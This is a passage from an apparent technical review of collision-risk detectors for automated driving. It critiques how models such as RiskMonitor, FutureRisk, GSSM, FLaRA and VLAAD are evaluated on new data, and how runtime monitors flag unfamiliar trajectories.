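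It also performs poorly on head-on approaches. The 55.6% figure combines missed collisions, late alarms, and timely alarms where braking did not prevent a collision, since a car that stops in front of an oncoming vehicle can still be hit. Counting how often the alarm came before the last moment for evasive action would help separate these cases. RiskMonitor-T did better than RiskMonitor-G in these scenes, the reverse of the other results, but with only five scenes and no confidence intervals, this may be due to chance.

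The improvement also does not prove that the alarms were well timed, since a car that stops early for any reason avoids some of the staged dangers. A useful control would shuffle the braking times between runs of the same type. If the collision rate fell almost as much, stopping itself would explain most of the improvement.

### FutureRisk and its physical limit

RiskMonitor can learn any relation between its inputs and collisions, including one that holds only in the training scenes. Luo and colleagues designed FutureRisk to be more constrained. It starts from the formula for the time a driver needs to react and brake, and a neural network can only multiply that time by a factor between one half and two. With the example values used at the start, the formula gives 3 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 6 s at 25 m/s. The adjusted time can therefore range from 1.5 to 6 s at 10 m/s and from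 3 to 12 s at 25 m/s. Even if the network had never trained on a closing speed of 25 m/s, it could not reduce the time there to the 1.5 s it might have learned at lower speeds.

A second part of the network estimates when a critical event will happen, meaning a collision, or braking or swerving harder than in 95% of comparable interactions. The risk is roughly the chance that the event comes sooner than the required time. Suppose the required time is equally likely to be 2 s or 4 s, and the chance of a critical event is 30% within 2 s and 60% within 4 s. The risk is then the average of 30% and 60%, which is 45%. A final learned correction can multiply or divide the odds by up to 7.4, which could move a score of 0.5 anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88.

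The physical limit applies only to the required time, not to the estimate of when a critical event will happen. FutureRisk covers only a four-second window of movement, so once the required time exceeds 4 s, increasing it further doesn't change the score, which then depends on the learned chance of an event within that window. Unless the formula's own upper limit keeps the required time below 4 s, the physical limit has the least influence at high closing speeds, where it would be most useful for unfamiliar cases.

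Luo and colleagues attribute about 70% of the score to the physical formula. They calculated this by comparing the size of the last correction with the score before it. But that earlier score already includes the learned event timing and the learned adjustment to the required time, so 70% overstates the formula's contribution.

The team also measured AUROC as they added the learned parts one at a time. They trained the model on DeepAccident but not on Bench2Drive.

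| Version of FutureRisk | DeepAccident | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Physical formula and learned event timing | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| With learned required time | 0.764 | 0.818 |
| With the last correction | 0.793 | 0.827 |

The learned adjustments improved the score by 0.062 on DeepAccident and 0.028 on Bench2Drive. These results don't show whether limiting what the network may change helps FutureRisk transfer to new data, because every version has those limits. Finding out would require training a version without them and testing it on both datasets.

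Another experiment removed the training signal for critical events. AUROC rose slightly on DeepAccident, from 0.793 to 0.821, and hardly changed on Bench2Drive. But the detector's score became much worse at ranking collision-free trajectories by how hard the vehicles had to brake or swerve. The signal therefore helps grade near misses, but a developer who only wants to detect collisions may be better off without it.

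### Reading the move to Bench2Drive

Luo and colleagues tested FutureRisk on a different dataset by applying the DeepAccident model to all 3,679 Bench2Drive windows without retraining. AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.827, while AUPRC fell from 0.490 to 0.354. Neither change reliably shows whether the model worked better or worse on unfamiliar traffic.

The rise in AUROC coincides with a change in labels from recorded contact to overlap, which is closer to what FutureRisk was trained to predict. The new labels could therefore raise FutureRisk's AUROC even if it worked less well on the new traffic.

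AUPRC depends on the base rate, which falls from about 20% on DeepAccident to about 9% on Bench2Drive. For a detector with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 10%, that change alone would lower precision from 55% to 34%. As a multiple of the chance level, FutureRisk's AUPRC rose from about 2.5 on DeepAccident to 3.8 on Bench2Drive.

Luo and colleagues could remove much of this ambiguity with data they already have. They could also label the DeepAccident test windows with the overlap test, then compare AUROC on the two datasets under one rule. Measuring recall and the false-positive rate at a threshold fixed on DeepAccident would remove the effect of the base rate. The traffic would still be less varied than it might seem, because both datasets come from the same driving simulator, CARLA.

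Even the DeepAccident result is modest, given that the model's input includes the crash itself when there is one. With an AUROC of 0.793, the model scores a random collision below a random safe trajectory about one time in five. A detector that had to predict crashes in advance would have less information.

### Learning from ordinary driving alone

The generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) learns from ordinary driving and needs no collision labels for training. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues present it in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026).

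GSSM learns how much space road users normally keep in a given situation, such as at a particular speed. It models this spacing with a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. Suppose the typical gap in one situation is 20 m and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4. Only about 0.13% of gaps are then under 6 m. If the typical gap in denser traffic is 10 m, with the same standard deviation, about 10% are. GSSM uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of very rare observations, to convert this rarity into a risk score, so a 6 m gap scores much higher in the first situation.

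Jiao and colleagues tested the model on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version that used only the vehicles' current motion reached an AUPRC of 0.9 and gave a median warning of 2.6 s. Testing on real events gives much stronger evidence about real roads than testing on simulated crashes. However, the positives include near-crashes, and the AUPRC cannot be compared with FutureRisk's without matching the base rates.

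GSSM was not trained on crash labels, so the crashes were new to it in one important way. However, its training data may have come partly from the same source as the crashes. The project's archive, *Data underlying the publication* (2025), contains training samples from highD, ArgoverseHV and SHRP2 NDS. SHRP2 NDS is an American study that recorded both ordinary driving and crashes. If a model is trained on the study's ordinary driving and tested on its crashes, the situations are new, but the sensors and the population of drivers are the same.

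GSSM did far worse on DeepAccident, where its AUROC was 0.567 and its AUPRC of 0.226 was barely above the base rate. On Bench2Drive, however, its AUROC was 0.817, just below FutureRisk's 0.827.

The DeepAccident comparison is uneven because only FutureRisk had trained on that dataset. Bench2Drive was new to both detectors, but its labels favoured FutureRisk, so the difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that FutureRisk transfers better. GSSM's low score on DeepAccident shows that its results on real crashes do not carry over to every kind of staged crash. Spacing may mean something different in DeepAccident because the simulation deliberately steers vehicles towards each other, but Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

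A more general objection, made by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, is that a rare arrangement of vehicles can be harmless and a common one hazardous. If most drivers on a busy motorway follow too closely, for example, a model of normal spacing will treat tailgating as normal. When the model is used in a place with different driving habits, the gap it treats as normal may also be too large or too small.

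Li and colleagues propose training a model on comparisons between pairs of moments. A moment shortly before a crash should score higher than an earlier moment in the same recording, and a dangerous encounter should score higher than an ordinary one. They create more pairs by changing the motion in ways that, by the laws of physics, must raise or lower the risk. If two moments score 2 and 0, the model gives an 88% probability that the first is more dangerous. Training adjusts the scores to make the known comparisons more probable.

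The method can train a new detector or correct an existing one. It was tested on real recordings from SHRP2 and the smaller 100-Car study. In the reported results, it had better precision at high recall and gave earlier warnings than methods based on indirect measures of danger, on both familiar and out-of-distribution data. This supports the paper's objection to using rarity as a measure of risk. But the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement, because the new training method also uses crash information that GSSM does not use.

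### Why do these detectors fail?

The RiskMonitor experiments provide the most detail about why the detectors fail. They give good evidence for one explanation, partial evidence for another, and only hints for the rest.

#### Missing relative geometry

Xiong and colleagues added RiskMonitor-G's components one at a time to find out why it beat RiskMonitor-T, using UniAD and nuScenes. Relative geometry raised AUROC by 6.2 percentage points and average precision by 17.2. The separate danger score for each road user added another 1.7 and 8.7 points. A deeper network did not improve the results. Adding the exact overlap between the boxes did not help either, apparently because the network could already calculate it from the distances.

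This test is sound because the team compared the versions on the same scenes and knew how they differed. It shows that many of RiskMonitor-T's errors occurred because it didn't have the distances in a usable form. But all the scenes came from nuScenes, so the test does not establish that geometry prevents a detector's performance from dropping when the data source changes.

The NeuroNCAP results give some evidence of how well these detectors work on new data. The table compares AUROC for six collision scores, all using UniAD. The first two and the last need no collision training, while the other three were trained separately for each dataset.

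| What the score uses | nuScenes | NeuroNCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the plan with predicted positions | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| Probability of overlap over all predicted paths | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| Tokens and relative geometry (RiskMonitor-G) | 0.903 | 0.872 |
| Plan and road-user tokens (RiskMonitor-T) | 0.824 | 0.776 |
| Plan token only | 0.810 | 0.641 |
| Variation in the plan under small random changes to the planner | 0.640 | 0.504 |

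The three scores that use predicted positions changed little between the datasets. The scores that don't use them fell by 0.05 to 0.17, and the last of these was no better than guessing. This fits the idea that distance means the same thing everywhere, while the meaning of a planner's internal numbers varies. But the intervals for NeuroNCAP are wide (0.41 to 0.79 for the score that uses only the plan token), and the scenes differ in difficulty. A proper transfer test is still needed, and this pattern is a reason to run one.

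Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of examples and their labels, lowered RiskMonitor-G's average precision by 22.6 points and removed most of the benefit of geometry, although other researchers have reported that it helps models with unfamiliar data. A likely reason is that mixup can blend two safe examples into a collision that is labeled safe. For example, if one car is 10 m to the left of the ego vehicle and another is 10 m to the right, their average position is on top of the ego vehicle. Because both original examples are labeled safe, the blended one is too, and the detector learns to classify a collision as safe. Xiong and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it separately.

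#### Objects that the planner did not detect

Even RiskMonitor-G, when used with UniAD, does poorly on collisions with undetected objects, which make up 10.6–20.7% of the nuScenes total. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it found 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones. The second figure is imprecise because it represents seven of about 40 collisions, but the gap is very large.

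Missed objects were a smaller problem with the other planners. RiskMonitor-G found 64% of collisions with missed objects for GenAD, 75% for VAD and 78% for SparseDrive. For VAD and SparseDrive, this was slightly more than its recall for detected objects. UniAD gives its later stages only the vehicles it is tracking, while RiskMonitor receives VAD's 100 most confident candidate objects, even those with low confidence. Xiong and colleagues counted an object as missed if the planner had no detection of at least 20% confidence within 2 m of it, so some missed objects may still have been among the low-confidence candidates that RiskMonitor could use.

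The difference in recall was measured, but the explanation is still partly conjecture. Objects that a planner misses may be small, hidden or far away, and collisions with them may be hard to predict even when the planner detects them. To test the explanation, researchers could add the missing objects to the planner's list and see whether the detector then raises the alarms. Measuring how many more objects the planner misses in a new city or with a new camera would also be useful. If it misses more, a detector attached to UniAD will lose recall even if everything it learned about collisions remains correct.

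#### Features tied to particular scenes

A detector might also learn to recognise individual scenes. Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's plan tokens with t-SNE, a method that tends to place similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. Tokens from the same recording clustered together, and in NeuroNCAP the training and test tokens hardly overlapped. On nuScenes, test samples that had caused false alarms filled one gap among the training tokens.

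The authors think this structure may explain why the detector does worse on new recordings, but the map alone cannot show that. T-SNE can exaggerate the separation between groups, and a detector may not use the features that make two scenes look different. The team tried mixup as a remedy, but it made no significant difference to RiskMonitor-T. This result does not settle the cause, because mixup could have failed even if the authors' explanation is right.

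The experimental design may have added to the problem. RiskMonitor learned from the planner's behaviour on the same 700 scenes used to train the planner. A planner may produce different tokens and make different kinds of mistakes on scenes it was trained on than on new ones. If so, the detector learned from an unusually favourable sample of the planner's behaviour. This too is conjecture, but a developer could easily check it by training the planner on half of the scenes, then comparing a detector trained on the other half with one trained on the planner's half.

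A similar experiment could test whether detectors rely on scene-specific features by training one on 10,000 plans from 100 scenes and another on 10,000 plans from 700 scenes, with the same number of collisions in each set. If the second did much better on new scenes, too little scene variety would be limiting performance, and recording more hours on the same roads would not help much.

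## How well do video-based detectors work on new data?

Detectors trained on one collection of dashcam video can rank collisions well on another, but the published tests rarely show why a score rises or falls, because the cameras, roads, weather and drivers all change at once. If a detector misses more collisions in the new video, the cause may be a change in how the images look rather than unfamiliar motion.

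Changing the lens alone can make a detector warn later on the same trajectory. In a simple camera model, a car's width in pixels is the focal length times its real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 120 pixels wide at 15 m. With a wider lens, whose focal length is 500 pixels, it reaches that width only at 7.5 m. Suppose a detector has learned to flag any car wider than 120 pixels. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it gives 1.5 s of warning with the first lens and 0.75 s with the second. A detector that divides the car's width in pixels by the rate at which that width grows would avoid this problem, because the ratio equals distance divided by closing speed for any lens.

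In a simulator, a tester can separate the effect of a new camera from that of a new trajectory by filming the same trajectory through a new camera and then a new trajectory through the old one. Suppose recall is 90% on familiar video, 60% with a new camera, 85% with new closing speeds and 55% with both. Someone who ran only the combined test would see recall drop by 35 points and might start collecting high-speed crashes, even though the camera accounts for 30 of those points. Tests on a second set of real recordings nearly always change both the camera and the trajectories.

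### Crashes from a video game

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Crash to Not Crash*, trained a classifier on rendered crashes and tested it on real ones. They modified the game *Grand Theft Auto V* so that a nearby vehicle sometimes went out of control while the player's car held its course. In 72 hours they recorded 7,720 crash scenes and 3,661 safe ones. The classifier received three frames, 0.1 s apart, with a box around one vehicle, and predicted whether that vehicle would hit the ego vehicle within 1.8 s.

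The team drew its test data from 122 YouTube crash videos, setting aside half of them to train rival classifiers. They used the last two seconds before each crash as the dangerous clip and, where the video was long enough, its first two seconds as a safe one. Both clips came from the same camera, so a detector could not use picture quality to tell them apart.

Many of the game's labels were misleading. A car might be following its lane normally, then swerve into the ego vehicle a second later because the game made it. The earlier moment was labeled "dangerous", although nothing in the picture suggested danger. Kim and colleagues therefore read each vehicle's speed, acceleration and turn rate from the game, projected its path assuming constant acceleration and turn rate, and kept the "dangerous" label only if this path crossed the ego vehicle's.

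| Training data for the image classifier | AUROC on real video |
|---|---|
| Real crashes | 0.873 |
| Game crashes, original labels | 0.909 |
| Game crashes, corrected labels | 0.915 |
| Corrected labels, and test images redrawn in the game's style | 0.916 |

The corrected labels helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from switching to the game data, which had over a hundred times as many crash scenes. None of the game-trained versions used labelled real crashes, though the redrawing step was trained on a separate set of unlabelled YouTube videos.

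Kim and colleagues also compared miss rates with every classifier set to a false-positive rate of 15%. For collisions 1.6 to 1.8 s away, their full method had an 18.5% lower miss rate than classifiers trained on real video. That false-positive rate is high for a detector that classifies each vehicle separately, because with five harmless vehicles in view and independent errors, it would flag at least one of them 56% of the time.

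For collisions less than 0.8 s away, the best classifier was a small network whose only input was the size of the vehicle's box in the three frames. Its overall AUROC was 0.881 when trained on the game and 0.877 when trained on real video, so the change of camera did not noticeably reduce its performance. The network may have learned to use the box's growth as well as its size.

Unlike the game data, the YouTube videos included crashes caused by a sudden stop. These would have been a good test of unfamiliar motion, but the paper does not report a separate miss rate for them.

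### When the source gives away the label

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer detector, VLAAD, along with one simulated and one real dataset. VLAAD adds a small trainable network to X-CLIP, a general model that matches video with text. Training uses captions such as "a vehicle collides with a pedestrian", but the finished detector takes only video as input.

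Most training clips say whether a collision happens but not when. VLAAD therefore cuts each clip into T short snippets, gives each a raw score z, and pools the scores:

clip score = (1/γ) × [log(e^(γz₁) + … + e^(γz_T)) − log T].

The pooled score is close to the average of the snippet scores when γ is small and close to the maximum when γ is large. If four snippets score 0, 0, 0 and 2, the average is 0.5, but the pooled score with γ = 10 is 1.86. One dangerous moment can therefore make the whole clip score as positive, and training pushes the detector to score that moment high and the rest low.

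The real dataset, Real-Collide, has 500 collision clips and 500 normal ones. The VLAAD model tested on it was trained on two other collections of real video, MM-AU and BDD-X, not on simulator data. It reached an AUROC of 0.766, while LLaVA-Next, a much larger vision-language model fine-tuned on the same two collections, reached 0.533. The results table doesn't indicate any retraining on Real-Collide, but some of the paper's example plots come from a "held-out 20%" of that dataset, so it is slightly unclear whether the other 80% was used for training.

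Koran and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not a miss rate, which can be calculated from those two figures for a balanced test set. VLAAD's accuracy of 0.726 and F1 of 0.703 imply that it missed about 35% of collisions and flagged about 20% of normal clips, at a threshold chosen on validation data. Its F1 is only slightly better than the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every clip in a balanced set.

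In both the training and test data, a detector can do well by recognising which source a clip came from. MM-AU consists of accident videos and BDD-X of everyday driving, so a detector can lower its training error by learning what each collection looks like. In Real-Collide, all the clips filmed from truck cabs are collisions, as are all the clips from COOOL, a collection of unusual road hazards. A detector that had only learned to recognise a truck's windscreen would classify every truck clip correctly. Koran and colleagues had annotators relabel all 1,000 clips by one definition, which removes differences in labelling between the sources but not differences in appearance. A separate AUROC for the Nexar clips, which include both classes, would help show how much the source matters.

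CARLA-Collide records crashes by the driving policy TransFuser++ in the CARLA simulator. Koran and colleagues trained on one virtual town and tested on another, Town 13. With X-CLIP's weights frozen, the AUROC was 0.522, close to guessing. Fine-tuning those weights on simulated video raised it to 0.655, and pooling over snippets raised it further to 0.672. The training and test crashes were the same throughout, so unfamiliar motion cannot explain the first result. Koran and colleagues attribute it to the simulator's plain textures and even lighting, which were rare in X-CLIP's earlier training data. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also lets more of the model's weights adjust to the task, which could help even with familiar images.

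CARLA-Collide also has a shortcut. Its crashes come from TransFuser++ and its normal clips come from an expert driving program, so a detector could learn to tell the two drivers apart instead of recognizing collisions. VLAAD's modest AUROC suggests that it gained little from this shortcut in Town 13.

One of the two results measures transfer between collections of real video, and the other measures transfer between simulated towns. Neither measures transfer from simulation to real video, because nobody has reported a score for the CARLA-trained VLAAD on Real-Collide.

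Koran and colleagues also fed VLAAD's score to TransFuser++ as an extra input. In Town 13, this raised the policy's overall driving score by 14%, but collisions per kilometre fell by only 2%, from 1.647 to 1.609. This experiment tests a driving policy, so it provides little evidence about how many collisions the detector catches.

### What the Nexar labels reward

Scores for video detectors also depend on when each clip ends. The dataset in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* gives each collision or near-collision an alert time, the earliest moment at which an attentive person could recognise the danger. Ten annotators each choose a moment, and the second latest becomes the alert time. On average, the alert time is 1.6 s before the event.

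The test clips last about ten seconds and stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 s before the event. Every event can supply a clip that stops at 0.5 s, but the two earlier stops are used only if the alert time comes before them. Nexar sets the alert time at the second-latest annotation. If the middle annotators put the alert 1.8 s before a crash and the second latest puts it at 1.2 s, the crash supplies no clip at 1.5 s. It would have supplied one, probably a hard one, if the dataset used the median. The score at 1.5 s therefore covers only dangers that nearly all the annotators could see by then. The score at 0.5 s, by contrast, includes some clips that stop before anyone could have seen the danger, and missing those is hardly evidence of a poor detector.

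The competition computes average precision at each of the three stopping times and takes the mean. The even split between positive and negative clips raises precision, but the negative clips are harder than ordinary driving because the cameras save video only after hard braking or sudden acceleration. A detector might raise fewer false alarms per clip in ordinary driving than it does on these clips.

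Nexar's set also includes only events with cars or trucks at the front of the ego vehicle, so a high score doesn't measure how well a detector handles crashes with cyclists or pedestrians, or crashes where the ego vehicle is hit from behind. The 1,344 test clips come from 568 videos, so anyone calculating a confidence interval should resample the videos rather than the clips.

### FLaRA on three other datasets

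In *FLaRA*, Caselli, Trinci and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Nexar and tested it on three other dashcam datasets without further training. FLaRA builds on V-JEPA2, a general video model that turns frames into lists of numbers. The detector takes two seconds of video, predicts the numbers for the next two seconds, and classifies that prediction. A second training objective compares the prediction with the numbers for the real future frames.

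The table includes BADAS, also trained on Nexar, and DSTA, an older detector trained on a different dataset. All three were tested on the same clips with the same labels, so the results in each row are comparable.

| Test set | Positive clips | DSTA, average precision | FLaRA, average precision | FLaRA, AUROC | BADAS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 672 of 1,344 (50.0%) | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
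| DAD | 13 of 314 (4.1%) | 0.047 | 0.673 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| DADA-2000 | 75 of 113 (66.4%) | 0.664 | 0.973 | 0.932 | 0.950 |
| DoTA | 327 of 367 (89.1%) | 0.891 | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.906 |

DSTA's average precision nearly equals the share of positive clips in every row, which is about what guessing would score. Its 0.891 on DoTA is high because most clips there are positive, and its AUROC of 0.481 is slightly worse than guessing. FLaRA's average precision of 0.988 on DoTA is an improvement over a chance level of about 0.891, and its lower score on DAD is more impressive.

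FLaRA's AUROC is higher on all three new datasets than on Nexar, but this doesn't show that the detector works better on unfamiliar roads. The Nexar clips stop at least half a second before the event, whereas on the other datasets the detector can use footage up to just before it. Caselli and colleagues found that both FLaRA and BADAS got worse on Nexar as the gap before the event grew, so timing probably accounts for some of the difference in AUROC. They could check this by ending the other datasets' clips as long before the event as Nexar's.

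Clip length may also raise the AUROC. DADA-2000 and DoTA have no normal clips, so the team used the first four seconds of crash videos in which the danger appeared later. This keeps the camera the same, as in the YouTube test, but the positive clips are longer, averaging 6.8 s in DADA-2000 and 5.1 s in DoTA. Because the AUROC uses each clip's highest score, a longer clip gives a detector more chances to produce a high score by accident. Cutting all clips to the same length would remove this advantage.

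On DAD, FLaRA beats BADAS by 18.4 points of average precision, which the paper presents as evidence of stronger generalisation. The 13 positive and 301 negative clips form 3,913 positive-negative pairs, and the AUROC difference of 0.011 corresponds to about 43 of them. The large gain in average precision therefore comes from a few changes near the top of the ranking. On the other two new datasets, BADAS has the higher AUROC.

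Comparing two versions of FLaRA is more informative. One version skips the prediction step and classifies the observed frames. On Nexar it matches the full model, with an AUROC of 0.873 for both. On the new datasets it scores lower than the full model: 0.807 against 0.936 on DAD, 0.897 against 0.932 on DADA-2000, and 0.874 against 0.900 on DoTA. A developer who tested only on Nexar would have had no reason to prefer the full model. The DAD figures depend on very few crashes, but the full model also scored higher on the other two datasets.

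FLaRA's ranking remains good on new data, but Caselli and colleagues do not report its miss rate at a threshold fixed on Nexar. Without that rate, we cannot tell how many collisions FLaRA would miss in a new fleet of cars.

The paper's average warning times don't measure how well a detector tells the two classes apart. They cover all thresholds, including very low ones at which a detector flags almost everything from the start. DSTA, which cannot tell the classes apart on Nexar, has an average warning time of 10.2 s. FLaRA's average on Nexar is 3.7 s, although people could see the danger only 1.9 s before the event. Caselli and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects danger well before a human observer could, but the average doesn't establish this because low thresholds can inflate it. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* sensibly proposes reporting recall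 and warning time only at thresholds where the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

These AUROCs can't be ranked against those of the earlier studies, because a higher AUROC may only mean that the task was easier. Kim and colleagues score one vehicle at a time, so every harmless car in the distance counts as a correct rejection. Koran and colleagues score ten-second clips, and in their simulated dataset the clip includes the collision itself.

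### Fixed cameras and detectors with no crash training

ACCIDENT, a benchmark of traffic-surveillance video, has an *Out-of-distribution* protocol that trains a model on 454 clips from outside the United States and tests it on 1,573 American ones. The organisers kept the amount of data close to that of their ordinary split so that a drop in score would mainly reflect the change of region. Surveillance cameras, road markings and the mix of crashes may all differ between countries, so the cause of a drop would still be uncertain. The leaderboard for this split had no scored entries.

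The benchmark also tests different tasks from collision detection. A model must identify when the accident happens, where in the picture it happens and what type of collision it is. All three tasks presuppose an accident, so they cannot measure false alarms. The footage also comes from fixed cameras looking down on a junction, rather than from a dashcam that moves with the car.

A separate competition on ACCIDENT required zero-shot methods, which must do the tasks without training on them. *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (Tatematsu and Takahashi, 2026) describes the winning entry. It prompts a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, with the whole video, then narrows down the time of the accident and marks the point of impact in a single frame. It scored 0.571, compared with 0.358 for the organisers' best baseline. Disagreement about the labels cannot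 explain much of the gap between 0.571 and a perfect score, because individual annotators averaged 0.979 for timing, 0.995 for location and 0.923 for collision type when compared with the consensus (supplement to *ACCIDENT*, Picek, 2026).

Zero-shot methods also exist for dashcam-style prediction. Seoul National University's *Sangmin Hong won the 1st place in the Zero-Shot Accident Anticipation Challenge* (2026) describes a winning method that combines pretrained video models with written descriptions of the scene and adds up signs of risk over time. The method was not trained on labelled accidents, so it could not have picked up shortcuts such as the truck windscreens. The announcement describes its generalisation as strong but gives neither a miss rate nor a false-positive rate. Zero-shot detection can also fail. When Koran and colleagues used the unmodified X-CLIP to score how well each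 Real-Collide clip matched the phrase "a car accident is happening", its AUROC was 0.499, which is no better than chance.

Once a detector is installed in a particular car, all its video comes from one camera at one height. *VAGNet* (2026), which presents another dashcam detector, suggests that future models could adapt to that view by training on the car's own normal driving, which can be collected without waiting for a crash. But every new example would show safe driving, so the detector could reduce its training error simply by lowering all its scores. A test on more normal driving would then show fewer false alarms, even if the detector had become worse at recognising collisions. To check whether it still recognises them, the developer would need crash clips that look as if they came from the same camera, perhaps made by inserting simulated vehicles into the car's own footage.

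## Can a system tell which trajectories its detector cannot judge?

A collision detector scores every trajectory, including those unlike anything in its training data. The 15-metre rule gives an answer at 25 m/s just as it does at 10 m/s, and nothing in the answer shows that it is more likely to be wrong at the higher speed. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which consists of a second score and a threshold. The second score rises when a trajectory is unfamiliar or when the detector is likely to be wrong. If it reaches the threshold, the system withholds the detector's output and passes the case to a fallback, such as a cautious stop, a simple rule-based check or a human driver.

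### What withholding can gain

Suppose 1,000 held-out variants contain 100 collisions, and the detector misses 20 of them. The monitor withholds 150 variants, including 30 collisions, 12 of which the detector would have missed.

| | Left to the detector | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions the detector flags | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Collisions the detector misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Collision-free variants | 780 | 120 | 900 |

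The detector misses 8 of the 70 collisions it still judges, so its miss rate falls from 20% to 11.4%. But this requires 150 fallbacks, 120 of them on variants without a collision.

A monitor that withheld 150 variants at random would remove about 15 collisions, including 3 that the detector misses. The detector would then miss 17 of the remaining 85 collisions, which is still 20%. The monitor in the example does better because it withholds collisions that are harder for the detector, which misses 40% of them.

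If the fallback is to brake, which is also the response to an ordinary alarm, the tester should also compare the monitor with lowering the detector's alarm threshold. The detector already flags 18 of the withheld collisions, so the monitor adds at most 132 new interventions. If lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 132 more variants would catch more than 12 of the missed collisions, the monitor's second score would not be worth using.

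### Signals of unfamiliarity

A system can look for disagreement between models. Suppose a developer trains several copies of a detector from different random starts, and some learn the 15-metre rule while others learn to divide the gap by the closing speed. Their answers match at 10 m/s but differ for a 30 m gap closing at 25 m/s, and that difference is a useful warning. If every copy learns the 15-metre rule, they all give the same wrong answer and the system gets no warning. Dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

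Distance in feature space measures how far the network's internal numbers for a new trajectory are from those for its training examples. This can fail for a similar reason. If training has left the network insensitive to closing speed, its internal numbers may be almost the same at 10 and 25 m/s, so the faster approach looks familiar. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports that the best layer to monitor varies between datasets and that researchers have no settled rule for choosing it.

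Reconstruction error measures how much a trajectory or image changes when a network compresses and then rebuilds it. The error should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, but a complicated familiar manoeuvre can be harder to rebuild than a simple new one. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, a separate rebuilding network may also generalise differently from the detector. It could then rebuild an input accurately even when the detector fails on it.

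Forecasting error works similarly, except that the network predicts the later part of a trajectory from the earlier part. A less obvious signal is the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss (the error score used in training) would change if a number inside the network changed. A large gradient means that a small change to the network would greatly affect how well it fits the trajectory.

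The gradient can clearly separate a confident mistake from an error of the expected size, even when their losses are nearly equal. Suppose one forecast has an expected error of about 2 m and is wrong by 2 m, while another has an expected error of about 0.5 m and is wrong by 1 m. For a bell-curve forecast with spread s and error e, the loss is log s + e²/(2s²), leaving out a constant. This gives 1.2 for the first forecast and 1.3 for the second. The gradient with respect to the forecast position has size e/s², which is 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second.

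### Forecasting the past

A monitor on the road cannot calculate the error of a forecast until the future arrives. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait by forecasting movement that the system has already recorded. Their method monitors a trajectory predictor, not a collision detector, and has four steps:

1. Take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that turns past movement and the road layout into a list of numbers.
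2. Split each recorded history in half, and stretch both halves by interpolation to the lengths that the network expects.
3. Train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the encoder's output for the first half. The decoder gives several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread.
4. On a new trajectory, compare this forecast with the recorded second half, and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer. The length of that gradient is the unfamiliarity score.

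The method does not change the original predictor's weights, so the predictor's forecasts stay the same. Calculating the score took 3 to 4 ms in the team's simulator tests.

The team first tested the new score on Shifts, a dataset of recorded drives whose test set includes cities and kinds of rain or snow missing from training. The score separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Using the loss itself gave only 51.0%, so nearly all of the score's ability to separate the scenes comes from taking the gradient. A familiar scene still scores higher than an unfamiliar one in 29% of random pairs. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since a car going straight in a new city can move exactly like one in a familiar city.

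De Vita and colleagues removed one kind of movement from the training data in Argoverse, another set of recorded drives, and tested whether they could use the score to recognise that movement.

| Movement removed from training | Best of three older methods, AUROC | Gradient score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 70.8% | 79.2% |

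These results are less dependable than the Shifts results because they varied more between training runs, and the unfamiliar trajectories often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so much data. A vehicle's monitor needs a fixed rule for whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar trajectories, and if it withholds cases with high scores when the unfamiliar trajectories have low ones, it withholds the wrong cases.

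The last experiment tested the monitor on crashes in Highway, a simple traffic simulator. The team trained a driving policy, recorded 10,000 of its collision-free episodes, and trained the monitor on those alone. The monitor then scored 1,000 safe episodes and, one second before impact, 1,000 that ended in a collision. Its AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% for intersections and 95.8% for roundabouts. A reconstruction method also reached 99.9% for merging but only 64.3% for intersections.

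This test uses the unfamiliarity score to detect collisions. The monitor was trained only on safe driving, so the result shows that movements just before these crashes differed from safe ones. It does not show whether the score can find trajectories that another detector would misjudge. A useful control would be to score safe but unfamiliar driving, such as safe roundabout episodes with a monitor trained on merging. If those scores were also high, the monitor would raise many false alarms in new places. The safe episodes should also be scored at a comparable stage of the manoeuvre, because otherwise the score may partly reflect how far through the junction the car is.

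One second is a short warning, too. The car approaching a stationary queue at 15 m/s in the earlier braking example needed 1.25 s.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

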